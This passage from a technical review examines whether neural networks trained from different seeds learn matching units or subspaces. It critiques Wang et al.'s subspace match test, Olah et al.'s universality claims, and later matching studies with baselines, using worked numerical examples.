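One deletion can trigger others, because it shrinks the subspace available to the other network. For example, let $a$, $b$, $u$ and $w$ be uncorrelated signals with mean zero and equal variance, and ignore rectification. Each network has three units, and ε is 0.5:

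| Stage | Net1 units left | Net2 units left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $a$, $b+u$, $b-u$ | $a+b$, $a-b$, $w$ |
| After testing Net1 | $a$ | $a+b$, $a-b$, $w$ |
| After testing Net2 | $a$ | none |
| After testing Net1 again | none | none |

The units $b+u$ and $b-u$ fail because Net2 has no $u$, so the closest match leaves a remainder 0.71 times their length. Without these units, Net1 can no longer reproduce $b$, so $a+b$ and $a-b$ also fail, although both would have passed at the start. The unit $a$ then has nothing left to match, even though Net2 could reproduce it perfectly at first.

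The score is zero, even though both networks contain $a$ and $b$ exactly. CCA would give canonical correlations of 1, 1 and 0, for a mean of 0.67. If we raise ε to 0.71, only $w$ fails, and the score rises from 0 to 5/6. A score near zero can therefore mean that two layers share nothing, or that most units narrowly miss the tolerance.

An invertible linear map of a layer can change the score when two layers match only partially, although *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes the score as unaffected by any such map. The description is correct when whole layers match, because the map doesn't change the subspace that all the units span together. In the example, one invertible map turns Net1's units into $a$, $b$ and $u$, and another turns Net2's into $a$, $b$ and $w$. Four of the six units then match exactly, so the score rises from 0 to 0.67. Unlike CCA, the test depends on how the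 shared signals are divided among individual units.

This makes the test relevant to convergent learning, but it also means that the test can miss a shared feature. A reviewer of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* raised this objection in the peer reviews that NIPS published in 2018. A weighted sum of all the units in one network might equal a weighted sum of all the units in the other, and the test would miss this if no smaller groups matched. The signal $b$ in the example is such a case. Neither network has a unit for $b$, but in both networks it is half the sum or half the difference of two units.

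### Finding the simple matches

A further algorithm searches for a small match containing a chosen unit. It starts with the maximum match, removes one other unit and recomputes the maximum match of the rest. If the new match still contains the chosen unit, the algorithm continues with it; otherwise it puts the removed unit back. Once it has tried removing every other unit, the remaining match has no smaller match inside it that contains the chosen unit. Wang and colleagues proved that the matches this procedure can produce, over all choices of unit, are exactly the simple matches.

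For exact matches, each unit has only one minimal group, provided that no unit in a layer is a weighted sum of the others. A layer pair then has at most as many simple matches as units. A unit can have many minimal groups if matches are only approximate, and Wang and colleagues showed that their number can grow exponentially. In their experiments, they therefore ran a randomized version of the search several times per unit and collected the distinct matches.

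A random search can miss small matches, as another of their examples illustrates:

$$x_1 = (0,1), \quad y_1 = (1,0), \quad x_2 = y_2 = (1,1), \quad x_3 = y_3 = (1,-1)$$

Suppose we search around $x_2$, which $y_2$ matches exactly. If the search happens to try removing $y_2$ first, $x_2$ stays in the match because $y_1$ and $y_3$ together also reproduce it. The search then continues without $y_2$ and ends with a group of four units. This can happen whenever a layer has redundant units, so repeated runs are necessary, and even they may undercount one-to-one matches.

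### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The number in a network's name is its count of weighted layers. The team trained ResNet18, ResNet34 and several VGG networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 91.1 percent for VGG11 to 95.3 percent for ResNet34. They also trained VGG16 on ImageNet.

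The first submission covered only VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Two of the three reviewers wanted stronger or broader experiments, and the final paper also includes ResNets and ImageNet.

In each setting, they trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the score over all ten pairs, at several values of ε. They used rectified activations on validation images. For convolutional layers, they averaged the scores from random samples of the outputs across images and positions. The scores varied little from pair to pair, an advantage over the one-to-one matching of 2015, for which Li and colleagues published results from a single pair.

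In most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in the deeper networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and, for the CIFAR-10 networks, near the output. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising because of the common belief that convolutional layers learn to extract specific patterns. They concluded that networks with the same architecture may learn different intermediate patterns.

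Wang and colleagues then examined the simple matches in two of the layers with higher scores. In a layer near the input, with ε = 0.3, the maximum match included 44 units of one network. In a layer near the output, with ε = 0.152, it included 118. The simple matches ranged up to about 40 units in the first layer and from about 85 to 110 in the second, and small ones were rare in both. Wang and colleagues concluded that almost no single unit or small set of units learns a similar representation, even near the input or output.

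The appendix shows two small simple matches, each from a fully connected layer of one randomly chosen pair of networks. Wang and colleagues displayed the nine images that most activated each unit in these matches. The reviewer who had raised the objection about shared weighted sums called the displays compelling and increased the paper's score. But these are only two cases displayed by hand, neither from a convolutional layer, and Agrawal and colleagues had pointed out that top-scoring images are a weak test of what a unit detects.

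### Why the scores rise near the input and output

Wang and colleagues didn't regard the higher scores at the two ends as evidence of convergent learning. Near the input, both networks receive the same images, and each filter has only a few weights. A 3 × 3 filter over three color channels has 27, so before rectification the outputs of any number of such filters span at most 27 dimensions, or 28 with biases. Two layers of 64 random filters would normally span the same 28 dimensions, so every unit would match even without training. Rectification makes the match inexact but probably preserves much of it.

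They argued that the layers just before the output have to be similar because two accurate networks must give nearly the same scores to the ten classes. That argument is too strong, because the scores depend on only ten weighted sums of the previous layer's units, and the rest of the layer could differ completely. For most units to match, their activation vectors must also lie close to the shared directions. Kornblith and colleagues later measured about ten shared dimensions in a last layer, which makes this plausible for well-trained CIFAR-10 networks.

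The VGG16 networks trained on ImageNet had no such similarity near the output, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the networks' relatively low accuracy. They noted in support that a trained and an untrained network, whose accuracies differ greatly, also have little in common near the output. But those two networks differ in more than accuracy. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so its networks need many more dimensions in their last layers, which could lower the score even if accuracy were the same. Comparing ImageNet networks of different accuracies would have separated the two explanations.

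The appendix also includes a rough untrained baseline. Two untrained networks were similar "to some extent", and more similar to each other than a trained network was to an untrained one. Wang and colleagues suggested that this is because initialization draws all the weights from the same distribution, so two layers with many units are like two large samples from one population.

Some of the similarity near the input may exist before training, as we would expect from the argument about 27 weights. And if untrained networks score above zero in the middle layers, near-zero scores after training would mean that training had made the networks less similar by this measure. Wang and colleagues plotted the untrained scores for one pair but didn't subtract them from the trained scores or discuss them layer by layer.

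### How strict the test is

The 2015 and 2018 results look contradictory partly because the two studies set very different thresholds. For a match between two single units, the other unit's subspace is just a line. If θ is the angle between the two activation vectors, the distance from one vector to that line is its length times sin θ. The pair therefore passes only if

$$\cos\theta \ \ge\ \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

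Rectified activations are never negative, so the cosine can't be negative either. The table lists the cosine a single pair needs and the share of a unit's squared length that its partner must explain.

| ε | Cosine needed | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 99% |
| 0.152 | 0.988 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 75% |
| 0.866 | 0.5 | 25% |

If we treat correlations as cosines, Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 corresponds to the last row. Their average semi-matched pair in conv1 has a correlation of 0.70, so it would fail at ε = 0.5 and pass only at about ε = 0.71 or higher. Adding more units makes a match easier, but often not by enough. The best linear map from all 96 conv1 units explained only about 68 percent of the variance on average, while a tolerance of 0.5 requires 75 percent for every unit.

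The reviewer who asked about shared weighted sums also questioned how to interpret ε. In the submitted version, the lower layers were highly similar only at ε = 0.5, and the reviewer called it "a bit heuristic" to conclude from this that they weren't similar. This is a good objection, because at ε = 0.5 three quarters of each unit's squared length has a counterpart in the other network, which most researchers would call substantial agreement.

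By the same arithmetic, two networks could have had many similar units and still shown no small matches. Near the output, where ε was 0.152, two units had to have a cosine of about 0.99 to form a one-to-one match, so a layer full of pairs with cosines of 0.95 would have had none.

Simple matches can be large even when two networks correspond unit by unit, as a construction in Wang and colleagues' appendix illustrates. They built it to show that there can be exponentially many simple matches. With 64 units per network and ε = 0.3, every unit has one clear partner, with a cosine of about 0.91, and is almost perpendicular to all the others. Each unit is 0.42 of its length away from its partner, so no pair is a match by itself. Each pair added to the group reduces this distance slightly, and it reaches 0.3 only when the group has 32 units from each network. The smallest simple match therefore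 contains 64 units. Finding large simple matches thus doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' proposal that networks differ "in details".

### Cosine and correlation

The cosine in Wang and colleagues' definition differs from a correlation because it is computed without subtracting each unit's mean. Suppose two units each output 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest, independently of each other. Their correlation is 0, but they are both active on a quarter of the images, so their cosine is 0.5.

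More generally, if both units have the same ratio $c$ of mean to standard deviation, and their correlation is $r$, then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r + c^2}{1 + c^2}$$

For the two units above, $c$ is 1. Setting ε = 0.5 requires a cosine of 0.866, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.73 for these units. If the units were active on only one image in ten, $c^2$ would be about 0.11 and the required correlation would be 0.85. The missing step therefore makes the test more lenient for units that are often active and makes little difference for units that are rarely active. In both cases, the required correlation is well above 0.5.

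In other cases, skipping the subtraction makes the test stricter than its rationale requires. If one unit outputs 1, 2 and 3 on three images and another outputs 3, 2 and 1, the next layer can turn the second into the first by changing the sign of a weight and adding 4 to its constant. The two should therefore count as equivalent under Wang and colleagues' reasoning about what the next layer receives, but their cosine is only 0.71, so they fail at ε = 0.5. Including a constant vector in every group's subspace would have fixed this.

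### Different representations or an unsuitable measure

Wang and colleagues ended their paper with two possible explanations for the result and didn't choose between them. Either networks trained from different seeds learn completely different representations, or subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. If the first is true, they asked how anyone can interpret a network when each initialization leads to a different one.

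*Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) argued for the second reading on two grounds. First, two networks can have identical outputs without any match in a hidden layer. Second, the subspaces of two unmatched layers can still be isomorphic, which Johnson took to mean that the layers are structurally similar. His numerical example of the first point doesn't work as printed, because its two networks have different outputs and share an identical hidden unit, but valid examples exist.

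Neither ground is strong. The test is meant to show whether networks with the same outputs differ internally, so finding a case where they do is not a flaw in the test. Any two subspaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, so by that standard a unit that detects dogs and a unit that detects staircases would have the same representation, because each spans a line.

Kornblith and colleagues provided better evidence against the measure. Using CKA, they identified corresponding layers almost every time, even though they had cited Wang and colleagues' result as one reason to think that intermediate layers have little in common. The networks agreed mainly in their high-variance directions, and a subspace match can easily miss this kind of agreement. For example, if 70 percent of every unit's squared length comes from signals that both networks share and 30 percent comes from a signal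 unique to that unit, no unit passes at ε = 0.5, and the score is zero.

But recognizing a layer doesn't require its units to match, so much of the first reading is still consistent with this evidence. Li and colleagues measured weak correlations in AlexNet's middle layers without relying on subspaces, deletions or a tolerance, and these correlations also indicate that most units there have no close counterpart. The 2018 experiments support a narrower claim than "completely different representations", namely that few units in the middle layers of these networks have a nearly exact equivalent in the other network, even as a weighted sum of several units.

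The score records only whether each unit passed, so it is unclear how far the units were from passing. Wang and colleagues could have reported each unit's distance from the full subspace of the other layer, before any deletion, for both trained and untrained pairs. Distances just above the tolerance would have suggested that the measure was unsuitable, while distances close to a unit's full length would have been strong evidence that the networks had learned different things.

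## How the results were used in arguments for universality, from 2018

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Universality is broader than convergent learning because it covers networks that differ in architecture and task as well as seed, and because it implies that networks also build their features from the same parts.

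### The universality claim and its evidence

Olah and colleagues took most of their examples from one network, InceptionV1. One of its early layers has units that each respond to curved lines at a particular angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Together, these curve detectors cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units detect curves. For instance, when they generated images to activate a unit as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit gradually stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation began to respond. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how the learned ones work, and it behaved much like the original.

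Their other main example of a low-level feature, the high-low frequency detector, was less expected. It responds to coarse patterns on one side of the region it covers and fine patterns on the other, which helps locate the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Olah and colleagues showed units of both kinds from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as evidence for universality. They also reported that a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on scene photographs instead of ImageNet, and form repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They called all of this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether such features are typical or exceptional.

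The seven arguments show what certain units in InceptionV1 detect, but the comparison with other networks rests on displays of a few units from each. Olah and colleagues did not report how many units recur. They also did not compare weights between networks, so they offered no direct evidence for the part of the claim about circuits.

They cited Li and colleagues only to show that different networks can develop highly correlated neurons. The citation is accurate but covers only the favorable part of the study, in which about a third of AlexNet's convolutional units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. The essay's 44 references don't include Wang and colleagues' negative result from 2018.

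Even so, Olah and colleagues didn't regard high correlations as conclusive. They noted that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies could correlate strongly despite being importantly different features. This is a real risk with ImageNet, because about a hundred of its thousand categories are dogs. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for dogs, which appear in 10 percent of the images, and another outputs 1 for fur, which appears in all the dog images and another 5 percent of the total. If both output 0 otherwise, their correlation is about 0.79, higher than the 0.70 that Li and colleagues' conv1 units averaged with their best partners.

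The objection is probably weaker for conv1 than for later layers, because a conv1 filter covers only 11 × 11 pixels, which leaves little room for two different patterns that nearly always occur together. To answer it for later layers, researchers would need the kind of evidence that Olah and colleagues gathered for curve detectors, but from several networks.

### Three claims under one name

"Universality" can mean that a feature exists somewhere in each network, that it sits on a single unit in each, or that the units of each network span the same subspace. The three can come apart. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be uncorrelated signals with equal variance, ignore rectification, and suppose Net1 has the units $a$ and $b$:

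| Units of Net2 | Contains feature $a$ | Has a unit for $a$ | Same subspace as Net1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ and $a$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | yes | no | yes |
| $a$ and $c$ | yes | yes | no |
| $a+c$ and $a-c$ | yes | no | no |

When Net2 has the units $a+c$ and $a-c$, a later layer can recover $a$ by adding them, even though no single unit represents $a$. Net2 does not represent $b$ at all.

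Although Olah and colleagues often found it most helpful to discuss individual neurons, they define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted sum of a layer's units. Their universality claim therefore requires only that networks share features, not individual units. In InceptionV1, which they studied, one layer has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and suspect that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. If a second network represented cars only in the spread-out form, the two networks would share the car feature without sharing a car unit.

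In AlexNet, the image patches for the best-matched pairs of units looked nearly identical in all five convolutional layers, so copies trained from different seeds share at least a few features in each of those layers. Raghu and colleagues found a small set of useful shared directions in a CIFAR-10 network, which also supports this claim.

No result from 2015 to 2018 is strong evidence against shared features, partly because a feature that seems missing may be in another layer or spread over several units. The closest to contrary evidence is Morcos and colleagues' finding that the later layers of generalizing networks remain quite dissimilar even when CCA can combine units freely. Some directions in one network therefore have no exact counterpart in the other, although these directions may be noise rather than features.

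Li and colleagues' one-to-one matching supports the claim that networks trained from different seeds share units in conv1 and, less clearly, in conv2. Their results for conv3 to conv5 count against it, especially in conv4. Wang and colleagues' failure to find small matching groups also counts against it, although their test was very strict.

In early layers, Morcos and colleagues' weighted CCA scores support the claim that networks trained from different seeds learn shared subspaces. Li and colleagues' clusters in conv1 and conv2 are only weak evidence for it, and Wang and colleagues' subspace match test is evidence against it in most convolutional layers.

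These results conflict less than they appear to, because CCA can detect a few shared directions even when the stricter subspace match test finds no match. The evidence is consistent with part of each layer's subspace recurring across seeds, and with units mixing that part with other signals. If so, many features are plausibly universal, but single units are universal mainly in layers near the input.

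### What later authors cited the 2015 study for

Li and colleagues reported both good and poor matches, so later authors could cite the study for opposite points and each describe part of the data correctly. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues cited it for the difficulty of one-to-one mapping. In 2020, Olah and colleagues cited it as evidence that networks develop similar units.

Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues wrote in *Agent Embeddings* (2019) that image classifiers reliably learn edge detectors in shallow layers, while more semantic representations "sometimes differ". They are right that shallow layers are more consistent than deeper ones, but "sometimes" is too weak for conv4, where very few units had a close match in another network. Hod Lipson is an author of both *Agent Embeddings* and the 2015 convergent-learning study.

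Chang and colleagues also applied the 2015 method to a new kind of network, which balances a pole on a moving cart. Each network had one hidden layer of 30 units. For every pair of networks, they computed a one-to-one matching and a semi-matching, and used the gap between the two summed correlations to measure how far the networks had diverged. The average gap in the hidden layer was 2.75 among ten networks that balanced the pole well and 3.13 among ten that balanced it badly. They concluded that good networks learn more similar representations than bad ones.

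The evidence for this is weak. The standard deviations were 1.96 and 1.7, several times the difference between the averages. Chang and colleagues also generated the weights of all twenty pole-balancing networks with another network they had trained for that purpose, rather than training each of the twenty separately.

The measure has a more basic fault. The gap shows how much correlation is lost by requiring one-to-one matches, which reveals little about how similar the units are. Two networks with nothing in common can have a gap of zero, because if every correlation between them is 0.1, both matchings have the same sum. In AlexNet, the average gap per unit is 0.04 in conv1 and 0.03 in conv4, so conv4 would count as slightly more convergent than conv1, although its units match far worse.

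More recent summaries emphasize convergence. In *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues describe the 2015 study as showing that separately trained networks often develop clusters of neurons with overlapping functions, which they take as a sign of "partial convergence". They are referring to the spectral clustering, but they don't mention that many of the clusters in the later layers contained units from only one network.

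Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, credit the study with finding that networks can learn individually similar features and that they share low-dimensional subspaces, which different units span in each network. They distinguish weak alignment, where an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one layer into another, from strong alignment, where individual units match after reordering and rescaling. In the terms used above, these are a shared subspace and a set of shared units, respectively. They also prove that weak alignment leads to strong alignment in networks that have no redundant units and solve hard enough tasks.

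The distinction is useful, but the summary is more favorable than the evidence from the period supports. The phrase "shared subspaces" comes from Li and colleagues, who used it for clusters whose subspaces they had not compared. Yamins and Nayebi present the study as early support for both kinds of alignment in vision networks, but their review of that literature omits the unmatched units in the middle layers and Wang and colleagues' test.

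### Later searches for recurring units

Several later studies again correlated single units, but searched for the units that recur instead of scoring a whole layer. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight vision networks that differ in architecture, task and training method. Five analyze images and three generate them. The paper credits its use of correlation to representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, and doesn't cite Li and colleagues.

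One of the generators produces 1,600 images, and each analyzing network processes them. The method then correlates every unit of the generator with every unit of each analyzing network, over all images and positions. Units can match across different layers, which the 2015 comparison did not allow. The method keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five most correlated units. It then selects the generator units that have such a partner in every analyzing network and merges those that respond alike into a single concept.

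About 50 concepts typically emerge, including object parts such as heads and hands as well as contours, shading and colors. The paper doesn't report a share of units, and one can't be calculated from the number of concepts because a concept may combine several units. The count also depends on how many networks the search covers. If 35 percent of a network's units had a partner in any given other network, and these matches were independent, only about 0.5 percent would have partners in all of five others. Real matches are not independent, since a common feature will recur in many networks, but requiring a match in every network still excludes many units that match in only some of them.

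Some evidence suggests that the matched units carry the same information. Reconstructing a photograph with a generator requires searching for the input that best reproduces it. This search works better when the generator's matched units must also agree with those of the analyzing networks. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, adding this requirement raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels.

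*Rosetta Neurons* also gives an example of the problem that Olah and colleagues had raised. One matched pair seemed to detect dogs' tongues, but both units also responded to a picture with no visible tongue, at the place where the tongue would normally be. They may detect the part of a dog's face where a tongue usually appears. The dictionaries for ImageNet add to this uncertainty because each covers only one class, such as a breed of dog. Two units that respond similarly to pictures of one breed might respond differently to other images.

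Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for shared neurons in small GPT-2 language models trained from different seeds, which is closer to the 2015 design than a comparison of unrelated networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. They compared models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's most correlated partner.

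They found that the number of matches grows more slowly than the number of neurons:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here $R$ is the number of matched pairs, $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, $c$ is a constant that depends on the model families, and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, the formula implies that the number of matches grows by a factor of 7 to 15, while the matched share of neurons falls by a factor of about 3 to 7. Pairs of untrained models had very few matches, and the number of matches didn't grow steadily with model size.

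Larger models have more units in common, but those units are a smaller fraction of each model. An author could cite the same data as evidence either that universality increases with scale or that it decreases.

### Best-matched units and whole layers

A search for recurring units can show that some exist, but not how typical they are. The mutual nearest neighbors rule always produces at least one match, because the two units with the highest correlation in the table are each other's nearest neighbors. The rule also sets no minimum correlation.

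One-to-one matching can leave out a unit that has a close partner. In the example used to illustrate it, unit a had a correlation of 0.9 with x, b had 0.8 with x, and c had 0.7 with y. If each unit must be the other's best partner, a matches x and c matches y. Unit b is left unmatched because x correlates more strongly with a, even though b has a closer partner than c does. The list of matches therefore doesn't show whether the remaining units are like b or have no similar partner at all.

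A selection of Li and colleagues' images of matched units could mislead readers. Someone who saw only the eight best pairs from each layer would conclude that conv4 converges as well as conv1, although a far smaller share of conv4's units have a close partner.

Dravid and colleagues found that the matched units also respond more selectively to a single concept than the others do, and that this difference grows with the size of the model. Their explanation is that the most useful features each have their own unit, which forms again in other networks, while less useful features share units in ways that vary from network to network. If this is correct, the units that are easiest to match are also the easiest to interpret, and studying them will make the whole network look more universal and more understandable than it is.

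Which matching result matters depends on its use. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features", a catalog that would apply to many models. Researchers compiling one need to find recurring features, so a list of good matches is useful even if it covers few units. But to find out how much of a full description of one network holds for another, researchers need the share of the first network's units that have a match in the second, counting in the total the units that a search for recurring features would not report.

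## Repeat measurements with baselines and newer methods, 2023–2026

The share of units with a match depends on what counts as a match, and Li and colleagues had no baseline for their threshold of 0.5. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) measured a baseline for a different network by matching units between untrained copies as well as between trained ones. At all but the narrowest widths they tested, two untrained copies matched better than two trained ones.

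### Matching in wider networks

Brown and colleagues started from the problem of averaging weights, which was also Li and colleagues' practical reason for matching units. Reordering one network's units to match those of a copy trained from another seed, then averaging the two sets of weights, usually produces a network that makes more errors than either original. Earlier studies had found that this increase in error shrinks as networks get wider. On CIFAR-10 it can fall below two percentage points, but on ImageNet it stays large. One possible explanation for the effect of width is that wider networks learn more similar units.

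To test this, Brown and colleagues widened ResNet20, a small ResNet, by factors of up to 32. At each width they trained two networks on CIFAR-10, with different initial weights and different orders of the training images. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the two networks' units and averaged the correlations of the matched pairs. The average hardly changed with width and stayed well below 1.

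Morcos et al. and Kornblith et al. had found that wider networks are more similar to each other when compared by whole layers. Brown et al.'s result shows that this does not hold for single units.

The penalty also shrank with width when Brown and colleagues averaged two trained networks without matching their units. The same happened when they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. Wide networks seem to be easier to average because they tolerate noise in their weights, and an unrelated network acts as noise. Being able to average two networks is therefore poor evidence that their units match.

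### Untrained networks as a baseline

Some units will inevitably match across random networks if the layers are wide. As Wang and colleagues had suggested, two wide untrained layers are like two large samples from the same population of filters. With infinitely many units, the two layers would contain the same filters and match perfectly.

The effect is large even at realistic sizes. If two networks have random filters with 27 weights each, as in a 3 × 3 filter over three color channels, and the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two units before rectification is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A filter's best partner in the other network typically has a correlation of about 0.33 when each network has 16 filters and about 0.55 when each has 512. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, which would probably raise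 both figures.

A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be notable in the small layer and ordinary in the large one. The 2015 shares may have this problem, because some of the conv1 units that Li and colleagues counted as matched might have passed the threshold before training. An AlexNet conv1 filter has 363 weights, which makes a close chance match less likely than in the example, but the smoothness of photographs makes one more likely. Only a measurement on untrained AlexNets would show which effect is larger.

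Brown and colleagues averaged their score over all the layers of a network, so it can't show whether the 2015 pattern across layers holds. For example, three layers with scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have the same average as three layers that all score 0.5.

They concluded that their comparison argues against convergent learning at the level of single units. That conclusion is reasonable if the question is whether training makes units more alike, but the untrained score is not the score that trained networks would get by chance. Two random filters may correlate at 0.5 because both respond to brightness. Two trained units that each respond to only a few images would overlap much less by chance, so a correlation of 0.4 between them could be less likely to arise by accident. Estimating that chance level requires a baseline made from trained units.

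### Rotating a layer's axes

Without rectification, every set of axes would serve a network equally well, because the next layer could undo any rotation, and poor matching would be no surprise. Rectification makes the choice of axes matter. Suppose two units receive the inputs $p$ and $q$ before rectification, and a 90-degree rotation changes these to $-q$ and $p$. Two images with $(p, q)$ equal to (0, 1) and (0, 2) gave different outputs before the rotation. After it, both units output zero for both images, so no later layer can distinguish the images.

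Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained a small convolutional network to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, then applied a random rotation to the first layer's values before rectification. They froze that layer and retrained all the later ones on the same images. They then repeated these steps from the second layer onward, one layer at a time.

Retraining could not repair the damage from rotating the layers. Each additional rotated layer raised the error by about as much as replacing the same layer with a random, untrained one. Rotating only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, and more so in deeper layers.

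So the choice of axes matters, even though two training runs produce different axes. There must be many sets of axes that work well, although a randomly chosen set usually doesn't.

Brown and colleagues also found a way to make the axes align. They trained one network, copied its early layers into a second, froze them, and trained the second network's remaining layers from a new random start. Freezing only the first two blocks of layers made the units in the later layers match significantly better. The same happened in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and in a vision Transformer.

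This suggests that some of the mismatch in later layers comes from earlier ones, since units that build on different inputs are less likely to match. If so, matching should get worse with depth, as it did from conv1 to conv4 in 2015. However, both networks in this test have shortcuts that carry early outputs forward. AlexNet has no such shortcuts, so the effect may be weaker there.

### Matching layers of different sizes

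One-to-one matching works only if both layers have the same number of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended it to unequal layers by letting a unit split its match between several partners. Their score is

$$s = \max_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ of the other, and $P_{ij}$ is the nonnegative share of the match given to that pair. If the networks have $N_x$ and $N_y$ units, the shares for each unit in the first must add up to $1/N_x$, and those for each unit in the second to $1/N_y$, so every unit in a network counts equally.

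For example, let Net1 have three units and Net2 two, with these correlations:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Each Net1 unit has a share of 1/3, and the shares assigned to each Net2 unit must total 1/2. The best plan assigns all of a's share to x and all of c's share to y. Both x and y need another 1/6, so the plan splits b's share equally between them. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.7/3 = 0.70.

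The result is the same whichever network we start from, whereas semi-matching would give an average of 0.73 from Net1 to Net2 and 0.80 from Net2 to Net1.

Khosla and Williams also showed that semi-matching can mislead when one network is larger. Suppose two networks of three units have nothing in common, and a third contains all six of their units. Semi-matching gives each small network a perfect score with the large one, which wrongly suggests that the small networks resemble each other. Soft matching gives each a score of only 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

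When two layers are the same size, the best soft-matching plan doesn't need to split any unit, so its score equals the average correlation under one-to-one matching. The averages in Li and colleagues' notebook, from 0.66 in conv1 to 0.34 in conv4, are therefore also soft-matching scores. Soft matching also can't help in the hypothetical case of six face units in one network and five in the other if the layers are the same size, because the sixth face unit would still get a poor partner.

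Soft matching assigns partners to every unit, even one with no real counterpart. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists a 2026 follow-up by Kapoor, Williams and Khosla on a "partial" soft-matching distance for networks in which only some units correspond.

Khosla and Williams used their score to test whether networks share axes or only subspaces. They trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then gradually rotated the activations of one copy toward a random set of axes. If the networks shared only subspaces, the original axes would match no better than the rotated ones, so the score would stay about the same.

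The score fell steadily as the rotation of the activations increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell in comparisons between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rotated activations contain the same learned information on different axes, so they provide a kind of baseline that untrained networks can't.

This is evidence against the view, suggested by Szegedy and colleagues' work, that a network's units are an arbitrary set of axes for a space. It also fits Brown and colleagues' results, because two networks' axes can align more than chance would predict even when the networks are far from having the same units.

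### Seed pairs compared layer by layer

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared networks one layer at a time, as Li and colleagues had done, and used both kinds of baseline. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks from different seeds, on ImageNet and separately on CIFAR-100. To limit the computation, they represented each channel by its value at the center of the feature map. Choosing a random position instead made almost no difference.

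For each layer, they fitted three maps from one network to the other. Linear regression allows any weighted sum of units, the Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, and one-to-one matching allows only a reordering of the units. The score is the correlation between the mapped activations and the other network's actual activations, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation.

All three scores fell with depth. Linear regression scored only slightly higher than a rotation, while one-to-one matching scored clearly lower than both. A rotation therefore recovers most of the information that two copies share, but matching single units misses a good part of it. Matching in the 2015 data also generally declined with depth, except that conv5 matched slightly better than conv4.

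Kapoor and colleagues tested whether units matched better than chance by applying a random rotation to one network's activations and matching the units again. The ranges below cover the convolutional layers of the ImageNet networks.

| Network | Score, original axes | Score, rotated axes | Advantage of original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
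| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the percentages as drops caused by the rotation, but a positive score can't drop by 202 percent without becoming negative. The percentages must be relative to the rotated score, so the original axes scored at most about three times as high as the rotated ones.

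The original axes scored higher than randomly rotated ones in every layer of these four networks, which is good evidence that networks from different seeds share some preference for particular axes. But a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence by itself. In all four networks, at least one layer scored above 0.55 on randomly rotated axes, and one ResNet50 layer reached 0.74. This can happen if a few shared directions account for most of a layer's variance, because almost any mixture of units will then have a large component along them.

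The worst layers scored only 0.20 to 0.29. Their units match better than chance, but a partner correlated at 0.29 explains less than a tenth of a unit's variance. Kapoor and colleagues say that alignment in deeper layers is above 0.5, but that can't be true of one-to-one matching in all of those layers.

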